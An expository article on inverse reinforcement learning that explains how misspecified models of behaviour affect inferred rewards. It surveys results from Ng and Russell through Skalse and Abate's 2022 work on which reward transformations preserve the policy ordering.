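# When inverse reinforcement learning recovers the right reward from a wrong model of behaviour

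## Inferring a reward when the model of behaviour is wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is an area of machine learning that tries to infer what an agent (a person, an animal or a machine) wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which gives a numerical score to each thing that can happen, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns a high total. IRL instead starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000) first stated the problem formally in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Economists who estimate preferences from sequences of choices work on much the same problem, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace how the two fields independently arrived at similar equations.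 The largest real-world application Rawat and Rust know of is by Barnes and colleagues, who fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and used it to recommend better routes.

Behaviour alone does not determine the reward. A driver who takes the slower road may enjoy the view, or may not know that a faster road exists. To choose between such explanations, an IRL algorithm needs a behavioural model, which is a rule for how preferences lead to actions. The models in common use are simpler than human behaviour, so they are almost always wrong to some degree, which statisticians call misspecification. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how far an agent may depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward goes wrong.

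### Decision processes, policies and returns

IRL researchers usually describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write an MDP as a list of six parts, (S, A, τ, μ₀, R, γ). For a driver crossing a city they might be the following:

- S is the set of states, here the junctions where the driver can be.
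- A is the set of actions, here the available turns.
- τ is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state once the state and action are fixed. The next state depends on nothing earlier, which is what "Markov" refers to.
- μ₀ gives the probability of starting in each state.
- R is the reward function. It assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition from a state s, by an action a, to a next state s′.
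- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of reward with every further step. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of the same reward now.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s). Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the return of a trajectory is its total discounted reward:

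G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Actions and transitions are both subject to chance, so the usual score for a policy is its expected return, J(π). The policy ordering ranks all policies by this score, with π₁ above π₂ whenever J(π₁) > J(π₂). It gives more information than the best policy alone, because it also shows which of two imperfect policies is better.

The last ingredient is the optimal Q-function, Q*(s, a). It is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible for ever after:

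Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, S′) + γ max_a′ Q*(S′, a′) ]

Here S′ is the random next state, and E averages over it. Q* appears on both sides, but exactly one function satisfies the equation. An action is optimal in a state if no other action there has a higher Q*, and an optimal policy takes only optimal actions.

### Two uses of a learnt reward

Ng and Russell wanted to use inverse reinforcement learning both to teach a machine a skill from demonstrations and to find out what reward a natural system, such as a foraging animal, is optimising. The inferred reward must meet very different requirements for each purpose.

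Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pursued the first purpose, using highway driving as their example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane choice and much else, and although Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, they did not believe they could write down the right weights. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R*(s) = w*·φ(s), with unknown weights w*. The expected return of a policy is then w*·μ(π), where μ(π) lists the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. If the learner finds a policy whose totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's, the returns of the two policies differ by at most ε for every weight vector of length at most 1, including the unknown w*.

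Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm need not recover the expert's reward (the weights w*), and they do not require the expert to be optimal. A machine trained this way drives about as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own reward, provided that the features cover what the expert cares about.

In the second use, people want the reward itself, and they rely on it where there is no behaviour to copy. Rawat and Rust give an example from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to compute what people would do, and how well off they would be, under other rates. If the estimated preferences are wrong, these predictions can be wrong even when the preferences fit past purchases perfectly.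 The same is true of a machine meant to act for a person in situations the person never demonstrated. Skalse and Abate distinguish the two uses at the start of their 2022 paper. They note that imitation can succeed with a reward that has little to do with the demonstrator's intentions, while studying an agent's motives requires the true reward or something close to it. They wrote mainly with the study of motives in mind.

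### Three standard models of behaviour

A behavioural model is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Most IRL algorithms use one of three such models. They differ mainly in how they account for mistakes, meaning actions that do not have the highest long-run value.

The oldest is the optimality model, which Ng and Russell used:

π(a | s) > 0 only if a maximises Q*(s, a)

An agent of this kind makes no mistakes, so an observer who assumes this model will take a slip as evidence that the action was among the best available. The observer also can't tell how much better one action is than another, since an advantage of 0.001 and one of 1,000 lead to the same policy. When several actions tie for best, the model does not determine how often the agent takes each of them. Skalse and Abate deal with ties by considering only which actions the agent takes, not how often.

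The Boltzmann-rational model, which Ramachandran and Amir brought into IRL in 2007, allows for error:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q*(s, a′))

Every action now has some probability, and better actions have more. The positive number β sets how strongly value governs choice. Near zero the agent picks almost at random, and as β grows its behaviour approaches optimality. (The papers call β the temperature, although a higher β means less randomness, the reverse of the usage in physics.) Taking logarithms gives a relation that makes inference easy:

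log( π(a | s) / π(b | s) ) = β ( Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b) )

The odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values, so the more value a mistake loses, the less often the agent makes it. The agent also plans without accounting for its own future errors, since Q* is computed as though every later choice will be perfect. Rawat and Rust therefore describe this as a model in which random choices are optimisation errors.

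In the maximal causal entropy (MCE) model, which comes from Ziebart's work around 2010, the randomness belongs to the goal. The agent maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)) ) ]

where H is the Shannon entropy of the agent's action probabilities. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain to take one particular action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The positive weight α sets how much randomness is worth in units of reward. The policy that solves this problem has the same exponential form as before, with 1/α in place of β and with a "soft" Q-function in place of Q*:

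Q_soft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, S′) + γ α log Σ_a′ exp( Q_soft(S′, a′) / α ) ]

The logarithm of the sum is a smoothed maximum that increases when there are good alternatives. If one state has two actions worth v each and another has only one, with all other actions far worse, a Boltzmann-rational agent values both states at v. An MCE agent values the first at v + α log 2, about 0.69α more. Skalse and Abate defend this as ordinary caution, arguing that an agent with limited reasoning ability avoids plans that a single mistake would ruin. For example, someone may well choose a direct train over a slightly faster route with several changes, because one missed connection would lose more time than the faster route saves.

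The same formula has another interpretation. Rawat and Rust show that the MCE model is nearly identical to a standard econometric model in which the agent optimises exactly and has no taste for randomness. Its choices look random because the observer cannot see everything it responds to. A good fit to data cannot show which interpretation is correct.

### A true reward, two rules and a learnt reward

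Skalse and Abate reduced the problem of misspecification to one equation. There is a true reward function, R*. The agent follows some rule g that turns this reward into behaviour, so the learner observes the policy g(R*). The learner works with its own behavioural model, f, and returns a reward function R_H under which f would have produced the very policy that it sees:

f(R_H) = g(R*)

The model is correctly specified if f and g are the same function, and misspecified otherwise. Both take only a reward function as input, so everything else that shapes the policy is part of the functions themselves, including β or α, the discount factor and the transition function. Skalse (2025), in a post also titled *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this makes it easier to reason about a wrong transition function. Even if f correctly describes how the agent decides, it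 can still be wrong about where the agent's actions lead.

One response is to make f more accurate. Psychologists have found that people discount the future in ways that no constant γ captures and that they weigh losses more heavily than gains, and an IRL algorithm can include such findings. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, agree that this helps but argue that some error will always remain, except perhaps in very narrow domains. This seems right, because a complete account of how people's preferences produce their behaviour would answer many of the open questions in cognitive science. The remaining question is how much error, and what kind, an IRL algorithm can tolerate.

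The equation's first simplification is that g(R*) is the whole policy, with the exact probability of every action in every state, whereas a real learner has only a finite sample. The equation describes the result an algorithm approaches as the amount of data grows without limit. Skalse and Abate assume that a large finite dataset gives much the same result, which leaves open how much data is enough.

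It also does not specify the algorithm. Ng and Russell solved linear programmes, Ramachandran and Amir sampled from a probability distribution over reward functions, and Ziebart and colleagues adjusted the reward step by step until the model's behaviour matched the data. Anything proved about f applies to every algorithm that assumes f and returns a reward that fits the data.

Usually many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and the equation does not determine which of them the learner returns. Rawat and Rust describe the various IRL algorithms as different principles for picking one. Ng and Russell, for instance, preferred the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives. In an appendix to their 2024 article, Skalse and Abate prove that choosing well among the fitting rewards cannot make up for a wrong model if any two rewards are classed only as equivalent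 or not. They count a model as robust only if it leads to an acceptable reward at least when it is correct. This requirement already forces all the rewards that fit a given policy to be equivalent, so the choice among them makes no difference. If the error is measured by a distance instead, picking a reward from the middle of the fitting set can lower the worst-case error, but by no more than the width of that set.

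### An example with two actions

Consider an agent who chooses between tea and coffee every morning. There is one state and there are two actions, and the reward for tea is higher by 1. Each choice leads back to the same state, so the future is the same either way and the gap in Q* is also 1, whatever the discount factor. Suppose that the agent is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2. The probability of tea is then

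1 / (1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.88

The learner has the right kind of model but the wrong parameter, β = 1. From the observed frequencies it computes log(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2, divides by its assumed β of 1, and infers a reward gap of 2. This is twice the true gap, but tea still has the higher reward. A policy in this world is a probability of choosing tea, and the true and learnt rewards both rank policies by that probability, so they give the same ordering. The inferred gap always equals the true gap multiplied by the agent's β and divided by the assumed β, so any positive assumed β gives the right ranking. The error would matter to anyone comparing the strength of this preference with another person's, or weighing it against a price.

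After a hundred mornings, the standard error on a frequency of 0.88 is about 0.03, so one standard error either way puts the inferred gap between roughly 1.7 and 2.3. This uncertainty is too small to change the ranking, but more mornings would narrow the range around 2 rather than the true value of 1.

Suppose a second agent has the same reward but ends up with coffee 88% of the time, perhaps because the labels on the machine are swapped. The learner computes log(0.12 / 0.88) ≈ −2 and infers that the agent prefers coffee. A system that maximised the inferred reward on the agent's behalf would always serve coffee, which the agent likes less.

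The learner cannot tell from the data whether its model is wrong, because for both agents it finds a reward under which the model reproduces the observed frequencies exactly. Rawat and Rust make a similar point about a common assumption in econometrics, where the analyst fixes the reward of one reference action in each state to calculate the others. If the fixed value is wrong, the model can still fit the behaviour perfectly while the estimated rewards are false. A learner that used the optimality model would be wrong even about the first agent. Since both drinks are chosen, it would treat both as optimal and infer a gap of zero.

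The size of the mismatch is also an unreliable guide to whether the learner will rank the rewards correctly. Given the true reward, the learner's model with β = 1 predicts tea with probability 0.73. An agent with β = 10 picks tea almost every time, a gap of 0.27, and the learner still ranks the drinks correctly. If an agent picks tea with probability 0.49, the gap is only 0.24, but the learner ranks the drinks in reverse.

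Errors can be much worse in larger problems. Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. But the tea drinker with the wrong β shows that some misspecification doesn't affect how the inferred reward ranks policies. Which differences between g and the algorithm's model f are harmless?

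## Early warnings that a wrong model gives a wrong reward, 2000 to 2021

The first IRL researchers worried more about ambiguity than about wrong models of behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, and stressed that too many reward functions would explain it. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell therefore added rules for choosing among the rewards that fit. One of them, which The Gradient's introduction to the field, *Learning from humans*, describes, penalises the total size of the rewards, so that the learnt reward is zero in all but a few states.

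Researchers soon allowed for people's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, trace the change to Ratliff and colleagues, who in 2006 let other policies outperform the observed one by a small margin. The Boltzmann-rational and MCE models followed and became standard. They work well when mistakes are random, because these average out over many observations, but badly when someone makes a mistake in the same direction every time. If a driver misjudges the same route every morning, each trip counts as further evidence that the driver likes that route. Evans and colleagues had shown by 2015 that such repeated mistakes cause errors in a learner that assumes noisy rationality.

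### Why better prediction is not enough

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2015 that no amount of data would solve this. In his post *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and Christiano considered even this version of the problem far from solved.

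Christiano argued that the table already predicts the person perfectly, so a machine that relied on it could imitate the person, mistakes included, but could not do better. To do better, it must distinguish the mistakes from the rest of the behaviour, which accurate prediction alone does not make possible. He therefore called the model of error "the main affair" in IRL. He doubted that writing down how humans depart from rational pursuit of their goals would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. He thought a simple error model was about right for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people act roughly rationally, but did not expect it to work for designing a city or running a company.

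In 2017 Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans gave a small example in *Model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning*. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Each day she either works, for a reward of -1, or relaxes, for a reward of 0. If she works, she also later receives a reward R, minus a tiny amount that grows with each day of delay. After the ninth day she can't get R. The learner knows everything except R. Alice relaxes for eight days and writes the paper on the ninth.

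An optimal agent would never do this. She would work on the first day if R is comfortably above 1, and not at all if it is below 1. But suppose that Alice discounts hyperbolically, as people commonly do, so that value falls steeply over the first days of delay and more slowly afterwards. She divides the value of any future effort or reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Writing the paper takes an effort of 1 and brings her a reward of 2.5 the next day. Working today then looks worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25, and working tomorrow looks worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 ≈ 0.33. Tomorrow looks better every day until the ninth, when the only alternative is no paper, so she writes it then.

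Steinhardt and Evans gave Alice's choices to two learners. One assumed an optimal agent with an unknown amount of random noise. After Alice had put off the work for six days, this learner was very confident that R was too small to justify the work, meaning that she did not care about the paper. An assistant acting on that estimate might have cleared the paper from her calendar. When she finally did the work, the estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started, because the learner could explain the whole sequence only by assuming a lot of noise. The other learner also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and it never became confident that Alice didn't care.

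A model can be wrong about what a person knows as well as about their biases. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, they may have wanted coffee, but a learner that assumes full knowledge will infer that they wanted a walk. Steinhardt and Evans also describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A learner that thinks the person enjoys the task predicts 99% of the days correctly. A learner that has identified the goal but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it may well predict less accurately. Choosing the model that predicts best can therefore favour the wrong reward. This is worse than Christiano's case, where prediction doesn't help but doesn't mislead either.

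Steinhardt and Evans considered the objection that finer detail about behaviour would show which explanation is right, since someone working towards a goal studies differently from someone who likes studying. They replied that researchers had similarly expected models with the tree structure of grammar to predict the next word better than simple models of word sequences, but the grammar-based models had not done so. Their last example is Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking may be false even though it predicts his behaviour across a wide range of hypothetical situations.

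### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

The learner takes f as given and solves the equation f(R_H) = g(R*) for R_H. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what happens if the learner has to work out f as well. They call the behavioural model a planner, p, and count a planner and a reward function R as a possible explanation of a policy π if p(R) = π. Like Christiano, they assume the learner knows the whole policy, and for simplicity they also assume the policy is deterministic.

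Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the same policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Watching an optimal agent in enough different environments reduces the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described, but it need not reduce this one. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the amount by which a policy's return falls short of the best possible. For any policy a machine chooses, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the highest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Without further assumptions, the learner cannot rule out that this reward function is the true one.

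A planner that ignores its input is a silly explanation, and the usual remedy is Occam's razor: prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. They then give three explanations that fit any policy π:

- The planner outputs π whatever the reward is, and the reward is zero everywhere.
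- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

A person who drinks tea every morning might want nothing and drink it anyway, want to do exactly what they do, or hate tea and always choose what they hate most.

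All three are about as simple as an explanation can be. Any pair that fits, including the true one, produces π when the planner is run on the reward, so it cannot be much simpler than π itself, and each of the three is only π plus a few lines of code. A similar trick reverses the true reward. It replaces the true reward R with −R, and the true planner p with one that flips the sign of its input before doing what p does. The two sign changes cancel, so the behaviour is the same and the program is hardly longer, but the person now appears to want the opposite.

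Armstrong and Mindermann point out some of the theorem's limits. Complexity depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the true pair could be the shortest, so they assume a "reasonable" language in which operations such as flipping a sign are short. They prove that the three odd explanations are close to the minimum, but only conjecture that the true one is not. They support the conjecture with two plausible arguments. The first is that a realistic planner must record how strong every bias is, including, for instance, why an irrelevant number seems to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The second is that people disagree about what counts as rational, across cultures and even with their own earlier judgements.

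The comparison between a reward and its reverse does not need the conjecture, but explanations that are "about as simple" can still differ somewhat in complexity. A standard simplicity prior halves the weight of an explanation for every extra bit of program, so a difference of 20 bits changes the relative weight by a factor of about a million. The theorem allows such a difference in either direction, so it gives no reason to expect a simplicity prior to favour the right sign, but it does not show that the prior must get the sign wrong.

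It also does not cover learners that assume something about the agent beyond simplicity. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone, and hope that a few minimal ones, together with enough data, will suffice.

### Learning the biases from data

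Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a learner could infer a demonstrator's biases instead of assuming them. They assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. This assumption doesn't exclude the reversed reward, so they also assumed either that the learner knows the true reward in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

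The tasks were mazes on a 14 by 14 grid. Seven squares carried a positive or negative reward, and moves sometimes slipped sideways. The twelve demonstrators were simulated. One was optimal, two discounted hyperbolically (only one of which foresaw its own temptations), one looked only a few steps ahead, one overestimated the chance of the most likely outcome, and one underestimated it. The other six were the same agents with Boltzmann noise added. Shah and colleagues used a neural network instead of a fixed behavioural model. The network imitates a standard planning algorithm and can adjust to the demonstrator's biases.

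Each learner received 8,000 demonstrations. With known rewards, it trained the network on 7,000 and then inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. Without known rewards, it first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The score is the percentage of the maximum true reward that a machine collects when it plans optimally for the inferred reward.

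| How the learner modelled the demonstrator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimality | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learnt the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learnt planner and rewards together, starting from optimality | 86.4% |
| Learnt planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, and it supports Christiano's warning about prediction. When the demonstrator was optimal and the experimenters moved the walls of the maze, the learner with no starting assumption predicted 72.4% of the demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the learner that started from optimality. But its reward earned only 2.6% of the maximum, compared with 88.5% for the other learner's.

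So modest assumptions did restore a usable reward, but using a neural network as the planner lowered the score. For the optimal demonstrator, a learner that planned exactly with the right model scored 98.1%, against 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. On their averages the two look closer, with about 11 points lost and 7 to 10 gained over assuming Boltzmann rationality. The gain is smaller when measured against whichever fixed assumption suited each demonstrator better. The planner learnt from known rewards beat that assumption for six of the twelve demonstrators, and by more than 5 points only for the two hyperbolic discounters with Boltzmann noise. Shah and colleagues also call it a strong assumption that people plan alike across tasks, since real people may use different shortcuts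 for different tasks.

### Wrong assumptions about the options

A learner can correctly model how a person chooses but be wrong about which options the person is considering. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys the more expensive of two packs of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one the shopper notices. A learner that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

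They measured the damage on four 20 by 20 grids with patches of lava and a goal worth 2 points. A simulated person picked the best path from a limited set, and the learner treated it as a Boltzmann-rational choice from a different set. Regret here is the true reward lost compared with a learner that knew the right set, so negative regret means the mistake helped. Below, each average comes from 24 random cases, and "the best path" means the best in either set.

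| Could the person choose the best path? | Options the learner assumed | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some false | −0.001 |
| No | Too many | 0.228 |
| No | Some missing, some false | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a wrong set of options often made no difference to what the machine did. In the first two rows, the losses and gains also cancel exactly, and Freedman and colleagues proved why. If the person would pick the same path from either of two sets, and each set is as likely to be the real one as the assumed one, then any reward lost by mistaking the first set for the second is matched by an equal gain from the opposite mistake. The average is therefore zero, although a single mistake can still lose a lot of reward.

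A few very bad cases dominate the bottom row. The worst had a regret of 24.7, and the spread is so wide that the mean has a standard error of about 1.3. Freedman and colleagues give an example of how such a case arises. Both paths open to the person were long and ran through lava, and the person took the slightly better one. The learner assumed that the person's other options were all shorter paths with less lava, so it inferred the opposite of the truth, that the person wanted to walk a long way through lava. Such a reversal requires the person's choice to be the worst option in the set the learner assumes. It cannot happen if the best path was open to the person, or if the learner's set includes all the real options and at least two of those differ in value.

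Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that a learner should err towards assuming too many options. This avoids the worst case but isn't safe in general, as the peanut shopper shows. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, while the learner also considered a path that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. This small error produced a regret of 0.666.

### Biases that reveal more than optimal behaviour

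Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a perfectly rational person need not be the ideal demonstrator. They had expected to confirm the assumption, natural until then, that irrationality is an obstacle. They built biased agents by changing the equation for an optimal agent's value, one part at a time. Changing the transition probabilities gives optimism or an illusion of control, changing the reward gives loss aversion, and changing the discount gives short-sightedness. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's true reward, so they could not have checked inferences about it.

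The main test used 20 random decision processes with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions. The score was the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner finally gave to the true reward, so lower is better. When the learner had the correct model of the agent, it scored better with a biased agent than with a rational one for at least one strength of every bias except the one based on loss aversion.

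A simulated driver that had to merge into traffic under one of four possible rewards shows why. When it planned seven steps ahead, it merged in much the same way under every reward, so its behaviour revealed almost nothing about which one it had. The learner's log loss was 1.383, close to the 1.386 (log 4) it would get by giving all four rewards equal probability. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, it left the road to overtake if its reward put enough weight on speed. The log loss fell to 0.690, about as good as narrowing four candidates down to two. The tea drinker is a simpler example, since noisy choices reveal how much better tea is and optimal ones do not.

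The benefit depends on knowing the bias. Chan and colleagues next had the learner treat every agent as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. The harm from this wrong model was much greater than any difference between the biases when the learner had the right model. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. In one grid, a short-sighted agent heads for a nearby reward because the larger, distant one lies beyond its horizon. The learner concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

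Still, a learner with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The same was true when the learner assumed heavy discounting but the agent actually ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, or vice versa. These results are encouraging but hard to interpret, because log loss counts only the probability on the exact true reward. A learner that doubled the reward gap between tea and coffee would score badly, even though its reward ranks all policies correctly.

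### Harmless and harmful errors without a rule

Some wrong models did little damage in these experiments. When Shah and colleagues used their exact planner for optimal agents on the noise-free demonstrators with other biases, the inferred rewards still earned 96% to 99% of the maximum for the two hyperbolic discounters and for the overconfident and underconfident agents, and 87.5% for the short-sighted one. For an agent whose only departure from optimality was Boltzmann noise, the same planner's reward earned 8.7%. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality can work in these mazes because the learner only needs to find the best square, and a demonstrator that eventually gets there reveals its location. This explanation depends on the maze, and the same bias could do more damage in another environment.

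Each study examined particular errors in particular environments, as did work from the same period on learners with the wrong transition function. Skalse and Abate observed in 2022 that most earlier research had tried to make behavioural models more accurate, and that Freedman and colleagues, who studied the effect of an error, had covered only one kind. They wanted necessary and sufficient conditions that would determine, for any f and g, whether the learnt reward is acceptable. The experiments had also not settled what "acceptable" means. Shah and colleagues measured the reward that a machine collects, Freedman and colleagues the loss relative to a better-informed learner, and Chan and colleagues the probability assigned to the exact true reward.

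## When two reward functions count as the same (2022)

The studies of 2019 to 2021 used different measures of a good learnt reward, and these can conflict. The learner that doubled the gap between tea and coffee fails by Chan and colleagues' measure but succeeds completely by Shah and colleagues', because a machine that maximises the learnt reward serves tea every time. Whether a difference between g and f is harmless therefore depends on which errors in the reward matter.

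Skalse and Abate sort all reward functions into classes, and accept a learnt reward if it falls in the same class as the true one. Requiring the exact true reward would be too strict. Several rewards produce the same behaviour under every standard model, so even a learner with a perfect model would fail. Numerical closeness is also a poor test. If coffee is worth 0, then rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for tea are almost equal but rank the drinks in opposite orders, while rewards of 1 and 100 are far apart but rank them the same way. Choosing sensible classes requires knowing which changes to a reward affect the comparison of policies.

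### Four ways to change a reward

Potential shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps. It assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state and changes the reward to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A student can study on Monday and sit an exam on Tuesday, with γ = 0.9. The only reward is 10 for passing, and a student who has studied always passes. If the potential is 10 in the state of being prepared and 0 in all other states, studying earns 0.9 × 10 = 9. After studying, passing earns 10 − 10 = 0 and skipping the exam earns −10.

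| Plan | Original rewards (Monday, Tuesday) | Shaped rewards (Monday, Tuesday) | Return under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study, then sit the exam | 0, 10 | 9, 0 | 9 |
| Study, then skip the exam | 0, 0 | 9, −10 | 0 |
| Do neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The returns agree because the agent gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it again, equally discounted, on departure. Only the starting state's potential remains, and subtracting it from every return from that state doesn't change how policies rank. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case in tasks that never end. With γ = 0.9, for example, a potential of −10 everywhere adds 1 to each reward. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) and proved that it preserves the optimal policies for any transition function.

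Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, defined two further changes. Next-state redistribution alters the rewards for the different states an action may lead to, but keeps their average:

E[ R₂(s, a, S′) ] = E[ R₁(s, a, S′) ]

Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 2 and 0 for reaching them average 1, and so do rewards of 1 and 1, or of 100 and −98. These rewards are equivalent because the agent chooses the action but not the outcome, so only the average affects its expected return. The reward for a transition that never happens can be anything. The equivalence depends on the probabilities. If the action led to the first state 90% of the time, rewards of 2 and 0 would average 1.8, while rewards of 1 and 1 would still average 1.

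Positive linear scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number:

R₂ = c R₁, with c > 0

Every policy's expected return changes by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same, as it did for the tea drinker's observer.

Optimality-preserving transformations allow much more. R₂ results from such a transformation of R₁ if there is some function ψ of states for which

E[ R₂(s, a, S′) + γψ(S′) ] ≤ ψ(s)

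holds for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is optimal in s under R₁. The condition makes ψ(s) the best expected return available from s under the new reward, and only the old optimal actions attain it. The other actions can earn anything that keeps them worse.

For example, suppose a person chooses every morning between tea, coffee and water, which have rewards of 3, 2 and 0. There is a single state, and γ = 0.9. If we pick ψ = 30, the new reward for tea must be 30 − 0.9 × 30 = 3, and the new rewards for coffee and water must be less than 3. Rewards of (3, 0, 2) therefore qualify, although they swap the rewards for coffee and water, and so do rewards of (3, −1000, 2.9). Potential shaping, next-state redistribution and positive scaling are special cases of this transformation.

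### The same best policies or the same ranking

Skalse and Abate work with two standards. Under the looser one, two reward functions are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies. The stricter one requires the same policy ordering, so that the two rewards agree about every pair of policies, including policies that choose at random. Here is how some other rewards for tea, coffee and water compare with (3, 2, 0):

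| Rewards for tea, coffee, water | Same optimal policies? | Same policy ordering? |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 1) | Yes | Yes |
| (6, 4, 0) | Yes | Yes |
| (3, 1, 0) | Yes | No |
| (3, 0, 2) | Yes | No |
| (2, 3, 0) | No | No |

The rewards (3, 1, 0) rank the three drinks correctly but fail the stricter standard. Someone who tosses a coin each morning to choose between tea and water earns 1.5 a morning on average under either reward. Someone who always drinks coffee earns 2 under the true reward but only 1 under (3, 1, 0), so always drinking coffee is better than tossing the coin only under the true reward.

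The looser standard is enough for a machine that is sure to find an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues point out that practical reinforcement learning algorithms often can't guarantee this, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering. For example, a machine that learnt the rewards (3, 0, 2) and couldn't provide tea would choose water, the drink the person likes least.

For the looser standard, Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards have the same optimal policies exactly when an optimality-preserving transformation turns one into the other. They left the policy ordering to future work. Later in 2022, Skalse and Abate showed that, with finitely many states and actions and every state reachable, two reward functions order policies the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, next-state redistribution and positive linear scaling.

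### Why no other change preserves the ordering

The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected return is linear in the reward. Write R̄(s, a) for the average reward of taking action a in state s, and d(s, a) for the expected discounted number of times that the policy π does so. Then

J(π) = Σ d(s, a) R̄(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. The visit counts d depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward. At γ = 0.9 they always add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The policy of always choosing coffee has counts of (0, 10, 0), so under the rewards (3, 2, 0) its expected return is 20.

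One direction of the theorem follows quickly. Redistribution doesn't change R̄, so it doesn't change J. Shaping subtracts the average potential of the starting state from every policy's J. Scaling multiplies every J by c. None of these can reverse the order of two policies.

For the other direction, suppose that two rewards order all policies alike. Skalse and Abate show that the visit counts of all policies fill a solid region, with no missing dimensions beyond those that the environment removes. In the example with three drinks, the region is a triangle with one drink at each corner. A reward gives each point of this triangle a height, its value of J, and because J is linear, the heights form a plane. Two rewards rank all the points alike only if their planes have parallel contour lines and rise in the same direction. One J must then be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

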